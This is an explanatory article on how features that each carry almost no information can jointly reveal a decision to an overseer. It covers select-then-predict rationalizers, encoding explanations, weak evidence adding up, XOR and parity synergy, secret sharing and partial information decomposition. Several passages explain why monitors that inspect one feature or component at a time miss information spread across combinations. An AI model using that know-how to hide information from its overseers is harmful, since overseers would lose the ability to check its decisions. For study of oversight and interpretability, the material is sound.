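# How individually uninformative features can jointly reveal an answer to an overseer

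## An explainer, an overseer and the information in a feature

People often explain an AI system's decision by pointing to a small part of the input, such as a few words of a text, a patch of an image or one entry in a table. This part is called a feature, and the person, method or model that picks it is the explainer. The overseer is the person or model that looks at the feature and judges whether the decision is right. This arrangement assumes that the features shown are evidence for the decision. The assumption can fail in an easily missed way, when each feature is nearly worthless as evidence but the whole set, or the explainer's choice among the possible features, reveals the answer. Research on the problem draws on information theory and on the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a limited verifier checks the claims of a more powerful prover.

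A reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look and writes, among remarks on aroma and carbonation, that it has "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A system predicts the five stars and highlights that phrase as its reason. An overseer who reads only the phrase would probably arrive at a similar rating and trust the system more as a result. The example comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), whose design has become one of the standard ways to build a text classifier that explains its predictions.

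### Selecting first, predicting second

Lei and colleagues split the system into two neural networks, a design called select-then-predict. The generator receives the whole review and marks each word as kept or dropped. The encoder receives only the kept words and predicts the rating from them. The generator is trained without labels showing which words to keep. Both networks train together on a single loss, which adds the squared error of the prediction, a penalty for every kept word and a penalty for every switch between keeping and dropping. The last penalty pushes the generator towards whole phrases. The selected text should be short and sufficient for the prediction.

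For the beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a system based on attention weights and 38% for an older kind of classifier. That is a good result, but it shows only that the words came from the right sentences, not that they are relevant to the rating. People relied on accuracy to judge relevance.

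The reliance seemed reasonable because the second network never receives the dropped words, so they cannot affect its prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. So if the second network predicts the rating correctly, it must have used the kept words. Classifiers usually train by minimising cross-entropy, a loss whose lowest possible value equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the selected text is known. A low loss therefore seems to prove that the selected text is highly informative about the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) stated the requirement as an equation in which the probability of each label given the selected words equals its probability given the full text.

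*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) applied similar reasoning to existing classifiers. Its method, L2X, trains a selector to find the few features most informative about a classifier's output. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, four of 49 patches were enough to reproduce the classifier's output 95.8% of the time, and the researchers presented this agreement as quantitative validation of the method.

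Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to show a single pixel per image. The second network still classified the handwritten digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot separate ten digits that well, so the accuracy must have come from something else. Explaining what went wrong requires a measure of how informative a feature is by itself, regardless of how it was selected.

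### Bits and precision

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a label takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy H is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and two equally likely answers have 1 bit.

With only two classes a single probability p fixes everything, and the formula becomes the binary entropy:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

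The entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 0.9 it is 0.47 bits, so someone who is rightly 90% sure of the class still lacks about half a bit of information.

The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). Suppose a collection holds 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the word "delicious" occurs in 45 of the positive ones and 5 of the negative ones. The uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen review is positive or negative is 1 bit. Learning whether the review contains "delicious" reduces that uncertainty by 0.17 bits on average. The reduction is small because three quarters of the reviews lack the word, and its absence is only weak evidence that a review is negative.

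The precision of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the class it is shown as evidence for. Of the 50 reviews with "delicious", 45 are positive, so the word's precision is 0.9. The remaining uncertainty within those 50 reviews is h(0.9) = 0.47 bits, so the word's presence removes 0.53 bits.

There are now two figures for the same word, 0.17 and 0.53. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses the kind that is conditioned on the feature being present. This makes sense for explanations, since an explainer can show only what the input contains. Unlike the textbook quantity, however, it can be negative. If 90% of all inputs belong to one class, and a feature occurs in the same number of inputs from each class, then seeing it raises the uncertainty about the class from 0.47 bits to 1, so the "information"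 is −0.53 bits. It cannot be negative when the classes are balanced.

An explainer shows different features for different inputs, so judging the explainer takes an average. Draw an input at random and let the explainer pick a feature from it. Then draw another input at random from all those that contain this feature. The average precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues link it to information by a simple bound for problems with two classes:

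average mutual information ≥ H(class) − h(average precision)

With two classes, the uncertainty left after seeing one feature is h of that feature's precision, so the average uncertainty is an average of values of h. Because h is concave (its graph bulges upwards), Jensen's inequality implies that this average is never more than h of the average precision. Suppose the classes are balanced and the explainer picks a feature of precision 1.0 for half of the inputs and one of precision 0.8 for the rest. The average information is 0.64 bits. The bound, which uses only the average precision of 0.9, guarantees at least 0.53 bits.

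For balanced classes the guarantee grows very unevenly:

| Average precision | Guaranteed average information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising precision from 0.99 to 1 adds more than twice as much information as raising it from chance to 0.1 above chance. Wäldchen and colleagues prefer to state their results in terms of precision because information rises so steeply as precision approaches 1.

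A high average precision also limits how many inputs can have a low-precision feature. If the average is 0.99, then the explainer's feature has a precision of at least 0.9 for at least 90% of inputs. More generally, Markov's inequality implies that the share of inputs whose feature has a precision of 1 − δ or less is at most (1 − average precision)/δ.

Given this, accuracy would be unnecessary as a test if people could measure precision, but they usually can't. Measuring precision requires other inputs that contain the same feature, and in complex data a feature large enough to indicate the class will very likely occur only once in the dataset. One can train a generative model to supply the missing inputs, but the measurement is then only as good as that model, which can learn the same biases from the data as the classifier it is meant to check.

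### A feature worth nothing

In a set of 100 pictures of boats and 100 of islands, sea and sky are visible in every picture. Sea has a precision of 100/200 = 0.5 as evidence for "boat". The uncertainty that remains after seeing it is h(0.5) = 1 bit, the same as before seeing it, so the feature carries 0 bits. The same is true if sea is visible in only 30 pictures of each kind, since 30/60 is also 0.5. Any feature found equally often in two balanced classes carries no information by this measure, however prominent it is in the picture.

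Now suppose the explainer shows the sea whenever the picture is of a boat and the sky whenever it is of an island. An overseer who has learned this habit is right every time. Wäldchen and colleagues use this example to show why accuracy cannot bound the information in features. The probability of a boat is 0.5 given that the picture contains sea, but 1 given that this explainer chose to show sea. Accuracy estimates the second probability, but people had read it as the first. Liu and colleagues find the same mistake in the formal argument from cross-entropy, where earlier work treated the training samples as if they came from the data alone, even though their distribution depends on the generator.

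### Information about the label and influence on a model

Precision and information, as defined above, describe how a feature relates to the true class. This is often confused with how a model uses the feature. L2X, for example, selects features that are informative about the classifier's output, which may be wrong. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the method's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the classifier's output matches the true probabilities of the label given the full input, and the predictions from selected features match the true probabilities given those features. Few trained networks are guaranteed to meet these conditions.

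A feature that carries no information about the answer on its own can still matter to a good model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Let Y be the answer, let X₂ be a nuisance variable unrelated to it, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. X₂ alone carries 0 bits of information about Y, but the best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly and weights both variables equally. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Many popular methods for scoring feature importance give suppressors a non-zero score, so a doctor would be mistaken to take a high score for age as a sign that age is associated with the disease.

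The reverse also happens. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then explained the model with two variants of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The observational variant, which preserves the correlations between features, gave body mass index credit for the model's predictions even though the model never used it. The interventional variant, which breaks those correlations, gave it none.

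They argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they support this with two tests. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, changing the features that the interventional variant ranked highest worked far better than changing those the observational variant ranked highest. In a search for the 40 genes behind a simulated drug response among 1,000 candidates, the observational ranking recovered more of them. Because the drug response was simulated, the second test is better evidence for the principle than for the size of the benefit.

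The same gap appears inside networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. They used probes, small classifiers that predict the count from the network's internal state, and activation patching, which transplants a piece of that state from one image's run into another's to see whether the output changes. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the state belonging to objects, but transplanting those parts did not change the output. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but a transplant could change the answer from one object to two. These results come from one network and synthetic images of squares and rectangles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reported something similar to the final-layer result in the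 language model Qwen3 14B. A concept's parent category was often readable from the internal state, but the directions that encoded it only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

An overseer needs information about the label to check whether a decision is correct. Even when each feature provides almost none, a combination can still provide it. Weak evidence adds up, so many features with a precision just above 0.5 may together determine the class. Information can also exist only jointly. For example, neither of two fair coin flips alone helps predict whether the two will match (the XOR example). The choice of feature can also convey the information, as it did with the sea and the sky, which results in an encoding explanation.

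## Weak evidence that adds up and evidence found only in combination

Suppose an overseer has to choose between two equally likely classes and receives ten signals, each of which points to the right class 60% of the time. One signal alone carries only about 0.029 bits, since it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to h(0.6) = 0.971 bits. But if all ten point to the same class, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of that class are about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

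### Adding up weak signals

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A signal that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when it supports the claim. Ten such signals, if they are independent and all support the claim, multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, which turns even odds into about 57.7 to 1.

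With many pieces of evidence it is easier to take logarithms and add. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that became public only decades later, measured evidence in decibans. One deciban is a factor of 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. Turing's example, with made-up statistics, is a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of it, so the odds start at 1 to 4. There are three clues:

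| Clue | Share among heart failure deaths | Share among other deaths | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.40 | 3.8 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10.00 | 10.0 |

The clues add up to 18.1 decibans. The starting odds of 1 to 4 count as −6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1.

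A signal that is right 60% of the time adds 1.8 decibans of evidence for the class it points to, and a signal pointing the other way subtracts the same amount. Some cancellation is usual because ten such signals all point to the same class in only 0.6% of cases. They split six to four in 36% of cases, which gives odds of only 2.25 to 1. On average, the ten signals provide about 0.25 bits of information, and an overseer who follows the majority and breaks ties with a coin toss is right 73% of the time. With 100 signals, the overseer is right about 98% of the time.

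Weak signals can be useful together even when nobody can tell which variables carry them. In *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, Helmbold and Long (2012) simulated data with 100,000 yes-or-no variables. Of these, 1,000 matched the class label (or its opposite) 60% of the time, and the other 99,000 were noise. The algorithm was trained on 100 labelled examples. About 2,800 of the noise variables would match the label in at least 60 of those examples by chance, so no test of a single variable could confidently separate the informative variables from the noise. A majority vote over many variables still reached more than 90% accuracy, and it was most accurate when most of the variables in the vote were noise.

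This is because noise mostly cancels out. Helmbold and Long prove that if k of the n variables in a vote are each right with probability 1/2 + γ and the rest are noise, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2γ²k²/n). If 1,000 variables are each right with probability 60% and another 4,000 are noise, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 1.8%.

### When the signals depend on each other

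Adding decibans is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known. Turing requires this independence both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. If heart patients often moved their beds downstairs in order to die at home, the first and third clues would overlap, and adding their decibans would count some of the evidence twice.

Independence can also hold under one hypothesis and fail under the other. A Vigenère cipher shifts the letters of a message along the alphabet by a repeating series of amounts. If the message is written in rows as long as that series, all letters in one column have the same shift. To test a proposed shift, Turing multiplied the factors for successive letters in the column, but warned that this was only a useful approximation. If the proposed shift is wrong, some other single shift produced the whole column, so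 the first letter is evidence about that shift and therefore about the second letter.

The extreme case of dependence is a signal copied nine times. The true odds stay at 1.5 to 1, but an overseer who treats the copies as separate evidence arrives at 58 to 1. Partial dependence falls in between. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, consider two measurements that average −1 in one class and +1 in the other, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. Either measurement alone classifies 84% of cases correctly. If their noise is independent, their average classifies 92% correctly. If their noise is identical, the second measurement adds nothing. Helmbold and Long show that voting can still work when dependence is limited. If each variable depends on at most r others, their guarantee weakens roughly as if the number of variables were divided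 by r + 1.

### Date of birth, sex and postal code

Evidence adds up in the same way when there are millions of possible answers, such as when someone tries to work out whose medical record they are reading. In 1990 the United States had 248 million people. On average, a person shared a ZIP code with about 8,500 people, a full date of birth with roughly 9,000, and a sex with half the population. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that the three details together were likely to single out 216 million people, or 87% of the population.

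Identifying one person out of 248 million takes log₂(248 million) = 27.9 bits. According to *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, a ZIP code supplies 13.8 bits, sex supplies 1 and a date of birth supplies 14.9. The total is 29.7 bits if the three are independent, which is nearly true (women live longer, so sex and age are slightly related). This is just enough on average. With 29.7 bits, there are about 870 million equally likely combinations, or about 3.5 per resident, so many people still share a combination with someone else.

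That makes 87% look high, and the way Sweeney counted probably explains much of it. Sweeney divided the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date, which is 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 for ages 19 to 24. If a group had no more members than combinations, Sweeney counted all its members as likely to be unique. But if 4,380 people are randomly assigned to 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them will have a combination that no one else has.

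In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) calculated that 61% of people in 1990 and 63% in 2000 would have no match if births were spread evenly over the year. Golle could not explain why this differed from Sweeney's figure, but suspected that the 1990 census data contributed because they gave ages by ZIP code only in coarse groups.

Golle's figures for 2000 also show how suddenly small additions can become decisive:

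| Known besides sex and ZIP code | Share of people singled out |
|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% |
| Year and month of birth | 4.2% |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% |

The month adds about 3.6 bits and the day another 4.9. The day has a far larger effect mainly because it brings the total close to the number of bits needed.

The estimates also depend on how people are distributed. Hayes (2014) gets 87% again by spreading 300 million people evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes and 36,500 birth dates. But real people cluster in populous areas and large age groups, where more of them share their details with someone else.

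A unique combination of features identifies a person only if someone has a list that links the combination to a name. Hayes describes a test in which Sweeney and two colleagues took 579 files that volunteers had posted on a genome project's website, each with a sex, ZIP code and birth date. They matched 130 of the files to a unique entry in voter lists, and the project's administrators confirmed that at least 121 of the names were correct.

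### Evidence that exists only in combination

Some staircases have a lamp with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. This is the XOR (exclusive or) function. In this table, 0 means down or off and 1 means up or on. The four rows are equally likely if each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The last column shows a different lamp, which is on only when both switches are up (the AND function).

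| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | XOR lamp | AND lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who sees only one switch, whether it is up or down, still has even odds of guessing the state of the XOR lamp. Each switch alone therefore carries 0 bits about the lamp, while the two together carry 1 bit. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call XOR the canonical example of synergy, which is information that a group carries but no single member does.

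Adding decibans is useless here. Each switch position has a factor of 0.5/0.5 = 1, worth 0 decibans, so the sum is also 0, even though the two positions together determine whether the lamp is on. The switches are independent overall, but once someone knows that the lamp is on, either switch determines the other. This dependence violates Turing's condition as badly as ten copies of one signal do, but an overseer who adds the decibans learns nothing instead of becoming too confident.

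The exact zeros depend on the switches being evenly balanced. If switch 1 is up 60% of the time, the lamp is on 60% of the time when switch 2 is down and 40% of the time when switch 2 is up. Switch 2 alone then carries 0.029 bits, exactly as much as one of the weak signals at the start of this section, while switch 1 alone still carries 0. Few features in real data are perfectly balanced, so a relation like XOR will often make single features slightly informative, but someone who notices this has no reason to suspect that the pair gives the whole answer.

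*Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023) adds noise to XOR by giving each combination of inputs its own probability of following the rule. If that probability is 0.9 for every combination, the pair's information about the output falls from 1 bit to 0.53, but each input alone still carries none. Single inputs become informative only if the rule is more reliable for some combinations than for others.

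XOR extends to any number of inputs as parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) treats parity as the general form of the XOR example. With ten fair bits, someone who knows nine of them has narrowed the 1,024 possible combinations to two, one odd and one even. Any nine bits therefore carry 0 bits of information about the parity, and adding the tenth determines it. This is a problem for monitors that inspect one component at a time. Testing pairs doesn't solve it, since testing every pair reveals nothing about the parity of three bits.

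### Sharing a secret

Cryptographers build this property on purpose. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Parity is enough when all n pieces are required. For example, one secret bit can be divided among ten people by giving nine of them random bits and the tenth whichever bit makes the parity of all ten equal the secret. The secret can't be recovered if any one of these bits is lost.

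Shamir's scheme avoids this by using polynomials. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The owner of the secret picks a random polynomial whose value at 0 is the secret, and hands out its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of pieces.

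For example, let the secret be 5 and the prime 7, and suppose any two of three people should be able to recover the secret. The owner picks a slope at random from 0 to 6 and happens to get 3. The line is 5 + 3x, and the pieces are:

- Person 1: 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves 1
- Person 2: 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 4
- Person 3: 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 0

Persons 1 and 2 can subtract their pieces to find the slope, 4 − 1 = 3. Going back one step from person 1's piece gives the secret, 1 − 3 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7. Person 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 1; if it were 1, the slope would be 0; and if it were 2, the slope would be 6. Each of the seven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so person 1's piece contains no information about the secret and a faster computer wouldn't help.

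Shamir's scheme combines the secrecy of parity with some of the safety of copies. If any three of five pieces are enough to recover the secret, the owner can lose two, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. Doing the same with physical locks quickly becomes impractical. For a cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present, Shamir cites a minimum of 462 locks, with 252 keys for each scientist.

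### Two meanings of "conjunction"

An overseer who sees only one switch learns very different amounts about the two lamps, though people may say of both that the answer lies in the conjunction of the switches. The AND lamp is on in one of the four rows, so the uncertainty about it is h(0.25) = 0.811 bits. If a switch is down, the lamp is off and no uncertainty remains. If the switch is up, the lamp is on half the time and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so each switch carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, while the pair carries the full 0.811.

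Most of the information about the AND lamp, 0.62 of the 0.81 bits, comes from adding up what each switch reveals on its own. The rest is available only to someone who sees both switches. An overseer who sees that one switch is down knows the lamp is off, but seeing that one is up raises the probability that the lamp is on from a quarter to a half, which leaves the overseer less certain than before.

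By this measure, an AND of many conditions is slightly easier to detect from its parts than an AND of two. With ten fair switches that all have to be up, the separate contributions account for about 87% of the joint information, compared with 77% for two. Each switch gives only about 0.001 bits, because the lamp is almost always off and there is little uncertainty to remove. With a parity of ten switches, the separate contributions account for 0% of the joint information.

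### Do the parts add up to the whole?

A simple test is to take the information that the whole group carries about the answer and subtract the sum of what its members carry separately. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) reviews this difference, called the redundancy-synergy index, along with several alternatives. The paper's values for AND and XOR appear below with the other cases. In the "two separate halves" case, the features are two fair bits and the answer is the pair, so each bit supplies a different half.

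| Case | Sum of separate information (bits) | Joint information (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one 60% signal | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Ten independent 60% signals | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Two separate halves | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| AND of two bits | 0.62 | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| XOR of two bits | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Parity of ten bits | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

The ten independent signals are much more useful together than any one of them, but they carry less information together than the sum of what each carries alone. This is because signals that tend to be right also tend to agree, so each new one partly repeats information from the others.

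Griffith and Koch give a formula for the difference between the information that signals carry together and the sum of what each carries alone. It equals the signals' dependence once the answer is known minus their dependence when it is unknown, both in bits. If the signals are independent given the answer, as Turing required for adding decibans, the first term is 0, so they never carry more information together than they do separately. For XOR, the first term is 1 bit, because each switch determines the other once the state of the lamp is known, and the second is 0.

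Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply a version of the test to groups of AI agents. They measure how well the group's present behaviour predicts its later behaviour, then subtract how well each agent's present state predicts it. In one experiment they describe, ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The difference was positive, so the group's behaviour contained more predictive information than the sum of what the agents supplied individually.

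A positive difference is good evidence of synergy, but a difference of zero or less doesn't rule synergy out, because overlap can cancel it. Griffith and Koch construct a case in which the answer is a letter and a digit. Each of two inputs reveals the letter, and the digit is the XOR of a further bit in each. Each input carries 1 bit about the answer and the pair carries 2, so the difference is 0, as it is when each input reveals a different half of the answer. But here both inputs reveal the same letter, and an overseer must see both to learn anything about the digit. Telling these two cases apart requires a method that measures overlap and synergy separately, such as partial information decomposition.

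## Measures of synergistic information

For two features and an answer, information theorists also call the redundancy-synergy index the interaction information:

interaction information = I(Y; X₁, X₂) − I(Y; X₁) − I(Y; X₂)

Some researchers reverse the sign of interaction information and call the result co-information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that interaction information equals synergy minus redundancy, which is why it is 0 for Griffith and Koch's letter and digit. If a, b and c are independent fair bits, the features in that example are (a, c) and (b, c) and the answer is (a XOR b, c), so 1 bit of redundancy (c) cancels 1 bit of synergy (a XOR b).

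With three features, interaction information measures how much the value for two of them changes once the third is known. Williams and Beer computed it for the parity of three fair bits, which is pure synergy, and for three copies of the answer, which is pure redundancy. Both came to +1 bit, so for larger groups the measure can't distinguish the two.

### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer's alternative is partial information decomposition, which splits the joint information into parts instead of taking a difference. With two features there are four parts. Redundancy is available from either feature, each feature may have unique information that the other lacks, and synergy is available only from both together. Three equations connect the parts to quantities that anyone can compute from the joint probabilities:

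I(Y; X₁) = redundancy + unique₁

I(Y; X₂) = redundancy + unique₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives synergy minus redundancy, but three equations can't determine all four unknowns. For example, all three still hold if we subtract 0.1 bits from each unique part and add 0.1 bits to both redundancy and synergy. Shannon's theory has no fourth equation, so a decomposition needs an extra definition of one of the parts.

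The freedom has limits if no part may be negative. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe the possible decompositions as points on a line segment. Redundancy can't exceed the smaller of the two separate amounts, and neither redundancy nor synergy can fall below 0. For some familiar cases this gives the following ranges, in bits:

| Case | Redundancy | Synergy |
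|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 0 | 1 |
| AND of two bits | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Letter and digit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Answer consists of two independent bits | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Two independent signals, each right 90% of the time | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0 to 0.211 |

A positive interaction information therefore means there is synergy, whichever definition one uses. The range of possible synergy values is also never wider than the information carried by the less informative feature alone. If each of two features carries 0.03 bits about the answer, any two nonnegative decompositions agree on the synergy to within 0.03 bits, and if one feature carries nothing, they agree exactly. So the choice of definition hardly matters for features that are nearly uninformative separately, but it does matter when they are informative separately as well as together.

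### Two definitions of the missing part

Williams and Beer define redundancy. They first measure how informative a feature X is about one particular outcome y of the answer:

i(y; X) = average of log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)] over the values x that X takes when the answer is y

They then take the less informative feature for each outcome and average over outcomes:

redundancy = Σ p(y) · min[i(y; X₁), i(y; X₂)]

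The AND lamp is on a quarter of the time. When it is on, both switches must be up, and seeing one switch up raises the probability of "on" from 1/4 to 1/2 (1 bit). When the lamp is off, a given switch is down in two thirds of cases, which raises the probability of "off" from 3/4 to 1 (0.415 bits), and up in the other third, which lowers the probability of "off" to 1/2 (−0.585 bits). The average is 0.082 bits. Both switches provide these same amounts of information, so the redundancy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. This equals the total information from a single switch, so there is no unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

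In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) base their definition of unique information on decisions. One person sees only X₁ and another sees only X₂, and each chooses an action whose reward depends on the answer. X₁ has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, the first person gets a higher average reward. Whether such a set exists depends only on how each feature separately relates to the answer, so they require the amount of unique information to depend only on those two relationships.

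Their definition considers every joint distribution Q in which X₁ has its true relation to the answer and X₂ has its true relation to the answer, while the relation between the two features may change:

unique₁ = the smallest value of I_Q(Y; X₁ | X₂) over all such distributions Q

The AND lamp can be rewired so that its two switches always move together. Both switches are down with the lamp off half the time, up with the lamp off a quarter of the time, and up with the lamp on a quarter of the time. Someone who watches only one switch and the lamp would notice no change. The first switch now adds nothing to what the second reveals about the lamp, so the unique information is 0. Redundancy is again 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits.

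The two definitions disagree about a simpler case, the two-bit copy, in which the features are two independent fair bits and the answer is the pair of them. Each of the four possible answers has probability 1/4, and learning either feature raises the probability of the true answer to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. Williams and Beer's measure therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Under the other definition, the joint distribution of the features and the answer cannot be changed, because the answer fixes both features. Each feature supplies 1 bit to someone who knows the other, so each has 1 bit of unique information, and redundancy and synergy are both 0.

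### What the word "synergy" covers

Under the approach of Bertschinger and colleagues, someone who knows only how each feature separately relates to the answer can never tell whether there is any synergy, because some way of joining the features that fits this knowledge always has none. They consider this natural and show that, among measures meeting their requirement, only theirs has this property. An overseer who tests features one at a time therefore can't tell whether there is synergy between them.

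A drawback of this measure is that it can count evidence that merely adds up as synergy. Take two signals that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each carries 0.531 bits about the answer, and together they carry 0.742. Because the signals are equally reliable, their separate relations to the answer are consistent with their being copies of each other. The measure therefore assigns them no unique information, 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.211 bits of synergy. That synergy comes only from having a second, independent piece of evidence, not from an interaction like XOR.

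Van Santen and colleagues tested this measure on 800 random distributions and found both redundancy and synergy in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution. A finding of "some synergy" by this measure is therefore not very informative.

Connected information separates the two situations better. Van Santen and colleagues take the relations between each pair of variables (X₁ with X₂, X₁ with the answer, X₂ with the answer) and find the highest-entropy joint distribution that preserves all three. Connected information is that distribution's entropy minus the entropy of the true distribution. It is 1 bit for XOR and for the letter and digit, and 0 for the two 90% signals. It is also 0 for AND, because the three pairwise relations force the lamp to be on exactly when both switches are up. A standard likelihood-ratio test can check from data whether connected information differs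 from 0.

Connected information is always 0 when the features and the answer are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a multivariate bell curve, because pairwise correlations then determine all the dependence among them. An analyst who fits a Gaussian to the data before computing synergy therefore can't detect an XOR.

### The disputed axioms

The two-bit copy has become the main test case in the dispute over definitions. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture redundancy, because it checks whether two features supply the same amount of information about an outcome, not whether they supply the same information. The paper offered a geometric alternative. Proponents of this objection turned it into an axiom called the identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the features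 when the answer is simply the pair of features. If the features are independent, redundancy must then be 0.

The opposing argument is that renaming the four answers 00, 01, 10 and 11 as A, B, C and D changes no probabilities, so it shouldn't change the redundancy. The new labels no longer show the answer as two separate bits. If the answer is A, the first feature rules out C and D and the second rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so in this sense even independent features share information. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, conclude that the intuition behind the identity property concerns how the answer came about, whereas if relabelling makes no difference, only the answer's statistics can matter.

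Another dispute is about answers with several components. Mutual information obeys a chain rule. If the answer is a letter and a digit, the information about the letter plus the information about the digit once the letter is known equals the information about both. Many researchers wanted the same rule for redundancy. Liardi and colleagues prove that no measure satisfying Williams and Beer's basic axioms can obey this rule, even for two features. The axioms are that the order of the features doesn't matter, that the redundancy of a single feature is its mutual information with the answer, and that adding a feature never increases redundancy.

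Their counterexample again uses two independent bits and an answer that consists of both. Under the chain rule, the total redundancy depends on which part of the answer comes first. If the first part is whether the bits match, its redundancy is 0 because neither bit alone provides any information about it. Once it is known, each bit determines the other, so the two features share 1 bit, for a total of 1. If the first part is instead the value of the first bit, its redundancy is 0 because the second feature provides no information about it. Once that value is known, the first feature provides no further information, so the total is 0. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that no decomposition can combine nonnegative parts, this chain rule and invariance to relabelling.

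An overseer who checks a yes-or-no decision can avoid much of this dispute, since the answer has no separate parts. The dispute matters in practice when the answer has several parts, such as the future state of several parts of a network.

### Three or more features

With three features, some parts combine redundancy and synergy. For example, one part is the information available either from feature 1 alone or from features 2 and 3 together. In Shamir's scheme for sharing a secret among three people, any two of whom can recover it, all the information about the secret belongs to another part, which is the information available from any two features but not from any one alone.

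The number of parts grows with the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics:

| Features | Parts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |
| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² |

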